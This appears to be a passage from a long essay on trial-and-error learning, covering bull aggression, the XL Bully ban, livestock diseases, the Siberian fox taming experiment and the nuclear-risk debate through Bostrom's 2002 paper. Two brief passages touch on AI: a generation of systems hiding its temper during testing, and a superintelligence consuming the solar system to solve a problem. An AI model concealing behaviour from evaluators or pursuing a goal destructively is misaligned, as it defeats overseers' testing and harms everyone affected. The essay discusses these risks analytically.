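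The comparison between 75 and 11 percent is the most useful because people had fed both sets of calves by hand. It suggests that bulls become aggressive mainly because they grow up without other cattle, and less because of contact with people. The one attack in 1,000 bulls is weaker evidence because it comes from the researchers' general experience rather than the experiment, and because attacks are much rarer than threats. The experiment included no dairy bulls, so it can't show whether dairy breeds are more aggressive by nature.

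Cattle-keepers had about ten thousand years to notice this, and many learned to distrust pet bulls. But the delay between cause and effect made the reason hard to find. A farmer whose bull turned on him could blame its breed, age or mood, and was unlikely to think of the pen it had slept in as a calf.

### What farmers changed

In *Preventing Bull Accidents*, Temple Grandin, a livestock-handling specialist at Colorado State University, recommends precautions that follow from this explanation. She advises moving dairy calves into group pens at six to eight weeks or, better, raising them on a nurse cow. A young bull with no other bull calves for company can be kept with older, heavier steers. She warns against playing butting games with a calf or letting it push with its head, and suggests that anyone who wants to pet it stroke it under the chin or on the shoulders. She also advises farmers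 to get rid of any bull that charges, or that stands sideways to people to display its size.

This last piece of advice is stricter than Hammurabi's law, because the farmer acts on a threat instead of waiting for an injury. It also goes against many people's instincts. North Dakota State University warns that more kindness and head-scratching make matters worse, because the bull comes to see its keeper as part of its pecking order.

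*Safe Handling of Large Animals (Cattle and Horses)* (Grandin, 2006) describes an ordinary pasture fence as a psychological barrier. Calves learn to respect it when a barb pricks them or a wire shocks them, and most never discover that as adults they could walk through it. Such fences hold cattle more than 99 percent of the time. But one bull that had learned to push over the posts tore out five new barbed-wire fences in an afternoon. Grandin says that no pasture fence can hold such an animal, and selling it is sometimes the only remedy. A fence can therefore work for years without being strong enough to stop a bull that has learned to break it.

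Artificial insemination let many farmers do without a bull. Danish farmers founded a cooperative for it in 1936, and farmers in New Jersey followed in 1938. A technician collects semen from a bull at a breeding station, where the staff have strong pens and know the animal, and one bull can serve thousands of cows. Farmers mainly wanted better sires, and safety was a side benefit. Previously, farmers sent most purebred dairy bulls to slaughter before anyone knew how much milk their daughters would give, largely because grown bulls were troublesome to keep. A good proven sire could double a herd's production in two or three generations, so farmers who got rid of their bulls young also lost some of their best breeding stock.

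Farmers may keep an animal they know is dangerous because it is useful. North Dakota State University says most dairies no longer need a bull on the premises, but in a survey of California dairies reported in 2003, 84 percent still used bulls for at least part of their breeding. A bull saves labour because it finds the fertile cows without help from the staff. According to the systematic review of on-farm safety, people who keep cattle on open land value mothers that defend their calves, even though these cows are more dangerous to handle.

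### How many people die

Cattle killed 108 people at work in the United States between 2003 and 2007, about 22 a year, according to federal labour statistics. The country has more than 90 million cattle. The Cattle Site's *Handling bulls safely* (2022), which also relies on federal data, reports that bulls make up 2 percent of American cattle but cause 48 percent of cattle-related deaths. On those figures, the average bull is about 45 times as likely to kill someone as the average cow, steer or calf.

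The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) examined 21 of these deaths, which occurred in Iowa, Kansas, Missouri and Nebraska between 2003 and 2008. In seven of them, the animal had been aggressive before and somebody had kept it anyway, much like the cases covered by Eshnunna's laws. Investigators found no such warning in the other fourteen. Even if every farmer had acted on every known threat, two-thirds of the deaths would probably still have happened.

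Dogs kill more Americans than cattle do. The CDC counted 468 deaths from dog bites and other dog attacks from 2011 to 2021, with yearly totals from 31 in 2016 to 81 in 2021. Each death is a disaster for a family, but even in the worst year other Americans could go on keeping dogs and trying to make them safer.

### Britain's XL Bully ban

The American XL Bully is a heavy, muscular dog with pit bull terriers among its ancestors. It became popular in Britain in the late 2010s. In November 2021 one killed ten-year-old Jack Lis in Caerphilly, Wales. More deaths followed. In September 2023, the day after two dogs killed Ian Price in Staffordshire, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak announced a ban.

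From 31 December 2023, it was illegal in England and Wales to sell or breed an XL Bully, and owners had to keep theirs muzzled and on a lead in public. From 1 February 2024, it was a crime to own one without a certificate of exemption, which also required the owner to have the dog neutered. Owners registered more than 50,000 dogs. The first restrictions came just over two years after Jack Lis's death, which is quick for legislation but gave breeders time to produce many more litters.

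The evidence on the ban's effect is still thin. The Office for National Statistics recorded 16 deaths from dogs in England and Wales in 2023, compared with six in 2022. The figures count deaths by year of registration, which an inquest can delay, so some of the people counted in 2023 had died earlier. Attacks continued after the ban. In May 2024 two registered XL Bullies killed their owner, Angeline Mahal, at her home in east London, where the muzzle rule did not apply. Press counts of police records found slightly more dog attacks of all kinds in 2024 than in 2023. The ban has also been expensive. The National Police Chiefs' Council put the yearly cost of kennels and veterinary care for seized dogs at £4 million in 2018 and more than £11 million by 2024.

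This is not enough to call the ban a failure. If ten deaths a year were normal, the total would often vary by about three by chance alone, so even a 30 percent fall could not be detected from a year or two of figures. Most attacks involve other kinds of dog, so the totals would hide an improvement among XL Bullies. The exempt dogs will also live out their lives, so most of any benefit should come in the 2030s.

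The older ban, in the Dangerous Dogs Act 1991, has a more discouraging record. It covered pit bull terriers and three other types. Tulloch and colleagues found that hospital admissions for dog bites in England rose from about 6 per 100,000 people in 1998 to about 15 in 2018. The ban may still have prevented some deaths, since nobody can know how many more of the banned dogs would have been bred without it. But it did not stop breeders from developing another large, powerful dog that was not on the list, the XL Bully. Britain's Kennel Club did not recognise the XL Bully as a breed, so the government had to define it by its build, including a minimum shoulder height of 20 inches for males.

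The RSPCA, Britain's largest animal welfare charity, opposes bans by type and wants the authorities to deal with individual dogs and irresponsible owners instead. This is closer to Eshnunna's approach and has the same weakness, because officials must wait for a particular dog to show that it is dangerous. A ban by type spares the next victim of an XL Bully, but it also restricts many thousands of dogs that would never have hurt anyone.

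### Diseases that nobody traced to the herd

People could learn from gorings and bites partly because they could see which animal was responsible. Even rabies, which can take months to appear after a bite, was recognisable as a disease that came from dogs. Eshnunna's rule on dangerous dogs may have been about rabid ones, since the Akkadian word it uses can mean "rabid". The World Health Organization (WHO) estimates that rabies still kills about 59,000 people a year, nearly all of them after dog bites, even though its source is well known.

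Other diseases gave no such clue. Brucellosis, which people can catch from goats' milk, causes fevers that return for months. British soldiers and sailors in Malta caught it so often that doctors called it Malta fever. In 1905 Themistocles Zammit, a Maltese doctor, found the bacterium in local goats that looked healthy. People had by then kept goats for about ten thousand years, and for most of that time anyone could have avoided the infection by boiling the milk, if they had known that milk was the cause. The army and navy stopped serving goats' milk in 1906, and the disease almost disappeared from the garrison within two years.

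Measles, a far larger case, has as its closest known relative rinderpest, the cattle plague that veterinarians eradicated by 2011. *Measles virus and rinderpest virus divergence dated to the sixth century BCE* (Düx et al., 2020) estimates that the two viruses separated around 528 BCE, with a plausible range from 1174 BCE to 165 CE. An earlier estimate had put the split in the eleventh or twelfth century CE. Düx and colleagues measured more accurately how fast the virus changes, using the genome of a measles virus from the lungs of a child who died in Berlin in 1912.

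The new date is the earliest point at which measles could have become a separate human disease. The ancestral virus may have split while it still lived only in cattle and reached people later. But the date fits the growth of cities. Measles gives survivors lifelong immunity, so it dies out unless a population is large enough to keep supplying new victims, which takes at least a few hundred thousand people. Few cities had reached that size before the first millennium BCE. Many herders may therefore have caught the ancestor of measles from their cattle without starting a lasting epidemic, which would have looked like evidence that living with cattle was safe.

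Virologists recognised only in the 1950s that measles and rinderpest were related, more than two thousand years after the two viruses probably split. WHO estimates that measles was killing about 2.6 million people a year before vaccination began in 1963. By then, knowing about the link to cattle was of little use in preventing measles, because people had been catching it from each other for centuries.

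In *The spatiotemporal distribution of human pathogens in ancient Eurasia* (2025), Sikora and colleagues searched DNA from the remains of 1,313 people who lived over a span of 37,000 years for traces of bacteria, viruses and parasites. Diseases that normally pass from animals to people appeared only from about 6,500 years ago and peaked about 5,000 years ago. They link this to the spread of livestock and to later migrations of herders from the steppe.

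If that timing is right, people had herded animals for about four thousand years before these diseases became common enough to find. A herder early in that period who judged the risks by his grandparents' experience would have been too optimistic. But the gap may partly reflect which remains happened to survive, and the method can miss infections that left too little DNA in bones and teeth. It also cannot detect measles or influenza, whose viruses carry their genes in RNA, so it probably undercounts the diseases that came from animals.

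Researchers also wrongly blamed cattle for human tuberculosis, until genetic comparisons in the early 2000s showed that the human strains do not descend from the bovine one. Dairy workers noticed that those who had caught cowpox, a mild infection from cows, seemed to escape smallpox, and in 1796 Edward Jenner used this observation to develop the first vaccine. The workers could make this connection because cowpox leaves visible sores on the hands soon after milking.

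Survival was also uneven. When measles reached Fiji in 1875, it killed perhaps a quarter of the population within months, although Fijians had taken no part in the experiment of living with cattle in crowded cities. People can now describe the feedback as forgiving only because humanity as a whole survived every disease that came from livestock, and that description leaves out those who died.

### The wren of Stephens Island

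Domestic animals that escape and live wild can do permanent harm. Stephens Island, a small island off New Zealand, was the last home of a flightless wren in the 1890s. The government opened a lighthouse there in 1894, and cats arrived with the people who built and ran it. One of the cats began bringing in the bodies of small birds, which an assistant keeper, David Lyall, saved for collectors. Nine went to the zoologist Walter Rothschild, who formally described the species. By early 1895 the bird was almost impossible to find, and it soon died out. The historians Ross Galbreath and Derek Brown concluded in 2004 that a growing population of feral cats was more likely responsible than Tibbles, the single cat that earlier writers had blamed.

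The error was easy to notice because the evidence turned up on the doorstep. But the bird was lost about a year after the first sign, and nobody on the island had the means or authority to catch every cat in time. The keepers did not get rid of the cats until 1925.

Conservationists have since applied the lesson elsewhere. Spatz and colleagues (2022) counted 1,550 attempts to remove harmful introduced mammals and birds from 998 islands worldwide, and 88 percent succeeded. These removals have saved many species, though not the wren. Its loss was irreversible, but people could still recover from the error by doing better on other islands.

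### Scoring the cases

The table scores each case against the five conditions for trial and error. The scores are judgements, and some could reasonably go the other way.

| Case | Many tries | Errors noticed | Errors survivable | Tries resemble the next case | Time to correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goring ox | Yes | Yes, at once | Yes, for the village | Mostly, since a gorer tends to gore again | Yes |
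| Bull reared alone | Yes | Late, after up to two years | Yes, for the farming community | No, since a gentle calf can become a dangerous bull | Yes |
| XL Bully | Yes | Yes | Yes, for the country | Partly, since breeders can produce a new type | Yes, though the law took two years |
| Brucellosis from goats | Yes | Not until 1905 | Yes, for most people | Yes | Yes, once people knew |
| Measles | Yes, though most may have been harmless | Not until the 1950s | For humanity, but not for many communities | No, since it became a human disease | No |
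| Cats on Stephens Island | One | Yes | Not for the wren | Yes, for other islands | No |

Measles and brucellosis score differently because measles spread among people without further infection from cattle, while people kept catching brucellosis from goats. Each new case of brucellosis was another chance to find the source, and removing it ended the problem. A doctor studying a measles outbreak in a city had no sick cow to find, and killing every cow in the country would not have stopped the epidemic.

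Measles may not count as a case where people had many tries. People and cattle had countless encounters, but a virus had to make the jump and take hold only once. Keeping cattle had an excellent record up to that point if we count encounters, but if we count lasting epidemics, people had a single try and did not know they were making it. Goring oxen, by contrast, killed people one at a time, so a village could learn from the first death before suffering the rest.

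## Making foxes tame in decades: the Siberian experiment since 1959

Dogs have lived with people for more than 15,000 years and cattle for about 10,500, but nobody can tell from those dates how long it takes to breed a tame animal, because the people involved were not studying the question. The Soviet geneticist Dmitri Belyaev set out to study it in 1959, with an experiment in Siberia in which he bred only the tamest silver foxes (red foxes with dark coats). Lyudmila Trut worked on it with him, took over after he died in 1985 and led it until her death in 2024.

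### Belyaev's idea

Belyaev had lost his job at a Moscow fur-breeding laboratory in 1948 because he would not give up genetics, which the Soviet state then rejected. According to Trut's *Early Canid Domestication* (1999), he continued his genetic research in the 1950s by calling it animal physiology, then moved to Novosibirsk to direct a new institute.

Belyaev wanted to explain why domestic animals of many species have floppy ears, curled tails or white patches, which are rare in the wild. Darwin had noticed this pattern, and biologists now call these traits the domestication syndrome. Belyaev suspected that people had selected for tameness alone and that the other traits came with it, because the genes that regulate fear also affect how the body develops.

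To test this, he chose the fox, an undomesticated relative of the dog, and selected only for tameness. He started with 30 males and 100 females, most of them from a fur farm in Estonia. According to *Human Social Evolution*, most farm foxes attacked or shrank back when a gloved hand came near, but a few were less aggressive and seemed curious about the glove.

### Scoring the pups

The staff tested each pup monthly, starting at one month old. A tester held out food and tried to stroke the pup, once in its cage and once in an enclosure where it could approach either the tester or other pups. At seven or eight months, when foxes mature, the staff sorted them into classes. Class III foxes fled or bit when someone touched them. Class II foxes put up with petting but showed no friendliness, and Class I foxes wagged their tails and whined. By the sixth generation some pups were licking the testers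 and whimpering for attention, so the team added a higher class, the "domesticated elite".

In the years before 1999, the staff typically let no more than 4 or 5 percent of the males and about 20 percent of the females breed. They did not train the foxes, and they kept human contact short, so that any tameness would come from heredity rather than upbringing.

The foxes bred once a year, so a generation took about a year. Trut recalled in Scientific American's *Wild Foxes Can Be Transformed into Pets in a Few Generations* that the elite class made up 2 percent of the foxes in the sixth generation. Its share rose to 10 percent in the next generation, according to Undark's *How to Tame a Fox and Build a Dog*.

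| Generation | Share in the elite class | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 6th | 2 percent | Scientific American |
| 7th | 10 percent | Undark |
| 10th | 18 percent | Trut |
| 20th | 35 percent | Trut |
| 30th to 35th (1999) | 70 to 80 percent | Trut |
| Figure given in 2017 | about 70 percent | Scientific American |

### The unselected foxes and the aggressive line

Better food or more skilled handling, rather than breeding, could have raised the share of friendly foxes, so the team compared the tame line with farm foxes that nobody had selected for behaviour. After 12 generations, the tame foxes had little more than half as much corticosteroid, a type of stress hormone, in their blood as the comparison group. After 28 to 30 generations, the level had halved again.

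The institute also bred a line for aggression. Tame foxes sought people out, while aggressive foxes were hard to handle. Both lines lived in captivity, so captivity can't explain the difference. *Genotyping-By-Sequencing (GBS) Detects Genetic Structure and Confirms Behavioral QTL* compared the two lines after breeders had kept them apart for more than 40 generations. It examined 48,294 points in the DNA and found significant differences at 68, three of them in a region that earlier work had linked to behaviour.

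A tame mother might also calm her pups by the way she raises them. To separate this effect from heredity, the team gave newborn pups to foster mothers and transplanted embryos between mothers that reacted differently to people. They concluded that genes accounted for about 35 percent of the variation in the foxes' defensive reactions to a tester.

Researchers outside Siberia have found similar differences. *Welfare of American mink, red and Arctic foxes, raccoon dog and chinchilla*, a 2025 review, describes a comparison between the offspring of tame-line foxes and ordinary Finnish farm foxes. The tame-line foxes were more willing to take food from a hand and had lower levels of the stress hormone cortisol, and crosses between the two groups were in between. Each group had fewer than 20 animals, but the intermediate result is what we would expect if the differences were inherited.

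### The breeder's equation

Breeders can estimate how much one round of selection will achieve:

response = heritability × selection differential

The selection differential is the difference between a trait's average among the animals chosen as parents and its average in the whole population. Heritability is the share of the variation in the trait that parents can pass on, from 0 to 1. The response is the change in the trait's average from one generation to the next.

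Suppose a breeder scores foxes for tameness from 0 to 10 and the average is 3. She breeds males that average 7 with females that average 5, so the parents average 6 and the selection differential is 3. With a heritability of 0.35, the response is 0.35 × 3 = 1.05, and the next generation should average about 4. The pups inherit only about a third of their parents' 3-point advantage because the rest came from upbringing, luck or being tested on a good day.

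The shares of foxes that bred in Siberia allow a rough estimate of how fast tameness increased there. If tameness follows a bell curve, the tamest 5 percent of males average about 2.06 standard deviations above the mean (a standard deviation is the usual measure of spread), and the tamest 20 percent of females average about 1.40. The parents together then average 1.73 above the mean. If pups inherit 35 percent of that difference, average tameness rises by about 0.6 standard deviations a year. After four years, the average pup would rank among the tamest 1 percent of the founders.

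The elite class grew more slowly than the equation predicts. Its share rose from 18 to 35 percent between the tenth and twentieth generations, a gain of about half a standard deviation on the same bell curve. The equation predicts slightly more than that for a single year. One likely reason is that the heritability estimate of 35 percent is for defensive reactions, and affection for people may be less heritable. The team also brought in foxes from commercial farms to avoid inbreeding, which would have pulled the average back. Selection also tends to reduce the variation it depends on, so the equation is more reliable over one generation than over ten.

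Some herders made no progress partly because they could not tell good animals from bad ones. The parents they chose were no better than average, so the selection differential was zero, and so was the response, however many centuries they continued. This was true of goat-keepers who did not know that milk was giving them brucellosis.

### The foxes from Prince Edward Island

*The History of Farm Foxes Undermines the Animal Domestication Syndrome* (Lord, Larson and colleagues, 2019) showed that the taming of the Siberian foxes began long before the experiment, on fur farms in eastern Canada, though people often tell the story as one of wild foxes that became pets in ten generations. Trappers had tried repeatedly to breed foxes in captivity, but most would not mate and the females often ate their young. Charles Dalton and Robert Oulton, on Prince Edward Island, succeeded in the 1880s by giving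 the foxes large enclosures with hollow logs for dens. By 1913 a breeding pair sold for 30,000 Canadian dollars. A photograph from 1922 shows Leo Frank, a promoter of the trade, holding one of his foxes in his arms. In 1928 he supplied 65 pairs to start a fur industry in Russia.

DNA supports this history. Researchers tested 24 foxes from the Siberian experiment, and all had maternal lineages from Canada. Lord and colleagues conclude that Belyaev was selecting for a friendliness that some of his foxes already had.

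Trut objected in Science News' *Russian foxes bred for tameness may not be the domestication story*. She agreed that a few farm foxes, fewer than 10 percent, were not very fearful or aggressive, but said her team had visited the big farms repeatedly and seen none of the other traits of the domestication syndrome there. She seems to have objected less to the Canadian origin itself. She later co-wrote *Missing history of a modern domesticate* (Johnson, Bastounes and colleagues, 2024), which places the first record of captive-bred red foxes in Atlantic Canada in 1896. Her 1999 article had also said that the founders were tamer than wild foxes.

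The Canadian history changes the starting date more than the conclusion. Selection can only favour differences that already exist, so a breeder needs a few calm foxes among many frightened ones. If the count starts with Dalton's first breeding pair in 1883 instead of with Belyaev, the tenth Siberian generation came after roughly 85 years instead of ten. That is still less than a hundredth of the time people have kept cattle. Lord and colleagues also describe dog breeders who started from nervous animals and changed their line within three generations, and an experiment by Belyaev with rats that produced significant changes in behaviour within 13.

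### Spots and floppy ears

The dispute about the other traits is harder to settle. Trut reported that white patches, floppy ears and rolled tails began to appear after eight to ten generations, and shorter legs and tails after 15 to 20. The tame foxes also matured about a month earlier and had on average one more pup per litter.

Lord and colleagues set three conditions for treating such a trait as a consequence of selection for tameness. The trait must appear or spread when selection begins, be significantly more common in the selected animals, and be more likely in the tamer animals within the selected group. They looked for evidence in the foxes and seven other species, including dogs, cats, goats and pigs, and found no species in which all three held.

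About 12 percent of the selected foxes had white patches, compared with 1 percent of the unselected ones, and 9 percent had curled tails, compared with 1 percent. Ears that stayed floppy longer than usual were very rare in both groups, at 0.23 and 0.17 percent. The herds were small, so chance alone could have made some traits more common in one than in the other. Canadian breeders had deliberately bred foxes with white markings, which would explain why the genes for them were present. A tester who expected spotted foxes to be friendly might also have unintentionally scored them more generously.

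Replying to Lord and colleagues in the letter *Straw Foxes* (2020), the archaeologist Melinda Zeder argued that finding these traits in the Canadian foxes does not refute the syndrome, because those foxes were already partly domesticated. Another 2020 reply, *Defining the Domestication Syndrome*, accepts some of the points about the foxes' origins but calls the three conditions too restrictive, since they exclude features that are nearly universal in domestic animals. Lord, Larson and Elinor Karlsson answered in *Brain size does not rescue domestication syndrome* that there is still too little evidence to conclude that the syndrome exists. *Shared reproductive disruption, not neural crest or tameness, explains the domestication syndrome* offers a rival explanation, that captivity makes domestic animals look alike by changing how they mate and raise young.

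Zeder's argument is reasonable within its limits, but it leaves Belyaev's hypothesis without its best evidence. The most useful test would be whether, within the tame line, the friendliest foxes are also the most likely to have spots. Lord and colleagues found no published data on this. In rats bred for tameness, white spots and reduced fear were not associated. For now, the experiment is strong evidence that breeders can make foxes tame quickly, but weak evidence that floppy ears result from tameness.

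### Horses bred for riding

Ancient DNA suggests that selection could also be quick among horses on the open steppe, though Bronze Age herders lacked the fur farmers' cages and record books. *Selection at the GSDMC locus in horses* (Liu, Jia and colleagues, 2025) examined 266 genetic markers linked to known horse traits in genomes from different periods, and found signs of selection near a gene called *ZFPM1* about 5,000 years ago. Mice without a working copy of this gene become anxious, so the researchers think that people were already favouring calmer horses.

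Selection near a second gene, *GSDMC*, began about 4,750 years ago. Variants there affect body shape in horses, and mice had straighter spines and stronger forelimbs when researchers switched the gene off. A rare variant became common by about 4,150 years ago, which took around 600 years, or some 80 generations at an average of 7.4 years each. As with the foxes, the variant already existed, so breeders did not have to wait for a new mutation.

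Horses with the variant left an estimated 20 percent more offspring, according to Science News' *Horses may have become rideable with the help of a genetic mutation*. If the ratio of horses with the variant to horses without it grew by a fifth each generation, the variant would spread from 1 percent of horses to 99 percent in about 50 generations, or some 370 years. This simplified calculation ignores that horses carry two copies of each gene, which would slow the spread, but it shows that a modest advantage can transform a species within a few centuries.

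Ludovic Orlando, who worked on the study, takes the speed of the change as a sign that people intended it. That may be too strong, because unconscious selection would have produced the same pattern if riders kept the horses that carried them well and ate the others. Even so, the riders knew what they wanted a horse to do. CNRS's *Animal domestication*, a statement from the French research agency, adds that breeders did not begin selecting for variants that made horses larger until the Iron Age.

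Anthony and colleagues, who think people domesticated horses earlier, point out that the method tends to date the start of selection too late. They estimate that selection near *ZFPM1* began as early as 3500 to 3400 BCE. If so, herders may have favoured calm horses for more than a thousand years before the modern type spread, and the change near *GSDMC* would then be the better example of fast selection.

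### Why mistakes in Siberia were cheap

Tameness itself did not require millennia. Early dog-keepers and herders took far longer partly because they had no clear aim, and partly because their animals were changing in other ways too. Dogs, for example, adapted to a starchier diet than wolves eat. The fox experiment did not address this kind of change, because both groups of foxes ate what the farm gave them.

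The experiment also began after the hardest step, getting wild animals to breed in captivity, because Canadians had already done this with foxes. When Belyaev tried to start with wild river otters, few bred in captivity, and Lord and colleagues report that he gave up. Trut counted only eight of 50 otters that contributed to the next generation. She still regarded the work as a success, but both accounts suggest that many wild animals fail to breed in captivity, leaving breeders with no offspring to select from.

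The Siberian project was safe because the foxes lived in cages and the staff were breeding them for tameness. Each fox had its own cage from the age of three months, so a vicious one could hurt little more than the hand of someone reaching in. A wrong choice meant losing one animal, which mattered little because the team had bred about 45,000 foxes by 1999, an average of more than 1,100 a year. The team also sold the pelts of the foxes they culled, which for years covered most of the project's expenses.

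Errors were also easy to see. Foxes that bit the tester did so before they were old enough to breed, which gave the staff months to decide what to do about them. The next generation lived in the same kind of cage, took the same test, and was on average only slightly tamer than its parents, so what the staff learned one year still applied the next. Neither breeders nor people who use breeding as a model for AI training could count on this if each generation were much stronger than the last or could hide its temper during the test.

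The staff had less control over traits they were not scoring. Foxes with underbites and overbites appeared after 15 to 20 generations, in the 1970s, but the team did not begin to study the skulls properly until 1990. The delay did little harm because foxes with these bites could still eat from a bowl.

The project came closest to ending in the 1990s, when the Russian economy collapsed and the institute could no longer pay for food and wages. The breeding herd fell from 700 foxes in 1996 to 100 in 1998. If those had died too, forty years of selection would have been lost, but the fur farms still had foxes, so somebody could have started again.

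## Risks that trial and error cannot manage: the argument from 1980 to 2002

Around 1980, people arguing about nuclear power began to ask how to manage a technology whose mistakes might go unnoticed for decades or, unlike a fox breeder's mistakes, might be too big to allow starting over. Over the next twenty years, that question grew into a general claim that trial and error cannot manage some risks at all.

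### Learning from reactor accidents

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania overheated and part of its core melted. Very little radiation reached the public, but many Americans took the accident as proof that nuclear power was too dangerous. Aaron Wildavsky, a political scientist at Berkeley, disagreed. He had recently written that a society which refuses all risks ends up less safe. In *Trial Without Error* (1979), a letter to *American Scientist* dated four days after the accident, he argued that engineers make a technology safe by using it and correcting what goes wrong. First models are rarely reliable, and the fewer trials people allow, the more faults remain. He compared demanding a guarantee against error to a threat from an old gangster film, "your first mistake will be your last", and wrote that the steam engine would never have survived such a demand.

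He also distinguished anticipation, preventing harm before it happens, from resilience, the ability to recover from it, and he wanted some of both. He thought people should guard against the most likely and most dangerous harms and rely on variety to handle the rest. He would even have limited nuclear power if it had seemed likely to take over the energy industry, because a country with many sources of energy can cope without one of them.

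The political theorist Robert Goodin disagreed in "No Moral Nukes", published in the journal *Ethics* in 1980. He accepted that people can learn by doing, but only where errors are small and people can recognise and correct them at once. He argued that nuclear power meets neither condition. A reactor that can have a small accident can, for the same physical reasons, have a large one, and engineers can't choose which. Radiation from a leaking waste store may also do its harm too slowly for anyone to notice in time to change the policy.

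In 1986 a reactor at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, exploded and spread radioactive dust across Europe. This was the kind of large accident Goodin feared, but engineers in other countries still learned from it. He objected that a nuclear accident might do too much harm to be an acceptable way to learn, which is a weaker claim than that nobody would survive to learn from it.

### Making errors small and early

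In *Averting Catastrophe*, Morone and Woodhouse (1988) tried to explain why risky civilian technologies had caused no catastrophe in the United States despite decades of warnings. They began by assuming that regulators had done a poor job, and were surprised to find a fairly intelligent process.

Morone and Woodhouse's conditions for trial and error are close to Goodin's. The effects of errors must be mild enough to bear, and people must get clear information about them fairly soon. They gave several reasons why environmental hazards often don't meet these conditions. An error can affect the whole globe, or do damage that lasts for centuries, as when chemicals pollute underground drinking water. Americans were also using more than sixty thousand commercial chemicals, too many for anyone to watch closely.

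Even so, the history of pesticides went better than they expected. Soon after American farmers began spraying arsenic compounds in the nineteenth century, beekeepers complained that their bees were dying. Entomologists netted a tree with bees inside, sprayed it as usual, and found that most of the bees died. By the 1890s experts were telling farmers to wait until the blossom was over. In late 1925 a British family fell ill from arsenic on American apples, and within months British newspapers had printed nearly a thousand cartoons, articles and editorials about it. Exporters cut the arsenic on their fruit to avoid an embargo. Harms that built up slowly took much longer to correct. By the 1920s some orchard soils held more than forty times the natural level of arsenic, and persuasive evidence against the insecticide DDT took about 25 years to accumulate.

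Morone and Woodhouse's best example of regulation is genetic engineering. In the mid-1970s biologists were learning to move DNA from one organism into another, and some people feared that altered bacteria would escape and start epidemics. American regulators banned the riskiest experiments, ranked the rest by danger, and required stronger containment for the more dangerous ones. Researchers then tested worst cases, mostly on the strain of bacteria that most laboratories used. As the results proved reassuring, regulators gradually relaxed the rules. By the mid-1980s biologists had done thousands of experiments with no known harm to health.

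From cases like this, Morone and Woodhouse concluded that when a problem seems unsuited to trial and error, people should change the problem until it is suited. If an error could be severe, they should put protection in place before they start learning from mistakes. If results are slow, they can try several approaches at once, as the builders of the first atomic bomb did with methods for enriching uranium. The Siberian fox breeders did something similar when they kept each animal in its own cage.

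The protection itself still has to work before anyone has tested it against the full disaster. Morone and Woodhouse point out that melting down a reactor on purpose would reveal only one of the many courses a meltdown can take. Engineers therefore test parts of the problem, as they did in 1985 when they deliberately drained the coolant from a small reactor in Idaho. As companies built bigger reactors, regulators recognised that they could no longer guarantee that the containment would hold. Without that safeguard, they could no longer safely learn from accidents and had to concentrate on preventing them.

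Morone and Woodhouse's evidence also has limits. They studied five hazards in one country and left out weapons. They called genetic engineering the easiest of the five, because laboratories could contain and test it, and found the greenhouse effect much harder. They defined a severe threat as one that might kill thousands of people a year, so the successes they describe are weak evidence about a threat to everyone.

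### The cost of forbidding errors

Wildavsky had encouraged Morone and Woodhouse when their project was in trouble. In his own book, *Searching for Safety* (1988), he argued that preventing errors can itself cost lives. Suppose a new drug would save 1,000 people a year, and regulators spend two extra years making sure it is harmless. About 2,000 people die waiting for it. Nobody can name them, but if the drug killed ten patients, newspapers would print their photographs. Wildavsky wanted people to judge a technology by its net benefit, counting both groups.

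Extra precautions can also be dangerous. Wildavsky and Nichols warned in *Nuclear Power Regulation* that one safety system in a reactor may interfere with another, so adding more systems often fails to make the plant safer.

The sociologist James Short reviewed the book two years later in *Hazards, Risks, and Enterprise* (1990). He explains that Wildavsky relied on a "rule of sacrifice", by which a whole system stays safe only if its parts take risks and sometimes fail. The separate herds of early villages fit this rule well. Wildavsky preferred resilience unless people can predict what is coming and know what to do about it.

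Short agreed that people must take some risks to gain safety, but thought Wildavsky gave new technology too much credit for longer lives. Scientists had discovered many supposedly new hazards by looking more carefully, and governments had improved people's health by monitoring it. Wildavsky had also said little about fairness, because he added up benefits and harms across society without asking who benefited and who was harmed. A family living beside a chemical plant may reasonably object to taking a risk for the sake of the whole society.

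The rule of sacrifice also depends on the parts failing separately. Short makes this point about backup equipment, which helps only if it doesn't break down for the same reason as the equipment it replaces. Likewise, if a mistake by one part of a society can destroy all the others, that part's failure protects nobody. Wildavsky's test for when to rely on prevention depends on how much people can predict and know, but not on whether they could recover from being wrong. By this test, people should rely on resilience against a poorly understood disaster even if they could not recover from it, in which case resilience would be useless. Wildavsky probably would not have accepted that result, since he agreed that society should sometimes try to prevent large-scale harm.

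### Bostrom's category of final risks

Bostrom's 2002 paper *Existential Risks* deals directly with disasters of this kind. It sorts risks by how many people they affect and whether those people can recover. A person can endure a stolen car, and a country can endure a recession. A fatal goring is terminal for the farmer but not for his village. An existential risk is both global and terminal. Bostrom defines it as one that would wipe out intelligent life originating on Earth, or permanently and drastically limit what it could become.

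He argues that people developed their habits for handling danger through trial and error, with hazards such as dangerous animals, hostile tribes, poisonous foods, car accidents, Chernobyl, earthquakes, wars and plagues. People met such hazards many times, and though each was terrible for its victims, none decided the long-term fate of the species. An existential catastrophe has never happened, so people have no instincts or customs suited to it, and if one did happen, nobody could use the lesson. Waiting to see what goes wrong and then limiting the damage would therefore not work. The line from the gangster film that Wildavsky offered as a parody describes this situation accurately.

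Bostrom concludes that people need foresight and must be willing to pay for prevention before anything has gone wrong. He warns that they can't necessarily rely on institutions that developed in response to smaller dangers. Under the goring-ox laws, a fine of 40 shekels makes an owner careful because he expects a court to collect it, but no court would remain after human extinction. Prevention also benefits every country, including those that pay nothing towards it, so each has a reason to leave the cost to others.

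Bostrom dates the first human-made existential risk to 1945, when American physicists tested an atomic bomb. Some had worried that the explosion might set fire to the atmosphere. It could not have, but he counts the test as a risk because people have to act on what they know at the time. He lists a badly programmed superintelligence among the later dangers, such as a machine that people ask to solve a mathematical problem and that turns all the matter in the solar system into a calculator to do it.

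The physicists of 1945 could not have used trial and error to find out whether a bomb would ignite the air. They calculated that it would not, and they were right. In 1954, the designers of a hydrogen bomb tested at Bikini Atoll expected it to release about six megatons of energy. It released fifteen, because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would contribute almost nothing. Fallout sickened people on nearby islands and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, but the designers survived and could correct their calculations. People can foresee a danger without trials, but if they rely on foresight alone, they can miss an error like the one about lithium.

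### Smaller disasters as practice

Bostrom's claim that there is no chance to learn from errors is true of the final error, but people may still learn something useful beforehand. In *Thinking with Whitehead about Existential Risk*, Burton objects that treating a catastrophe as a single event, which either happens or doesn't, diverts attention from the process that leads up to it. An asteroid is on its path long before it strikes, and a nuclear war would also grow out of earlier events. People can watch these processes and interrupt them.

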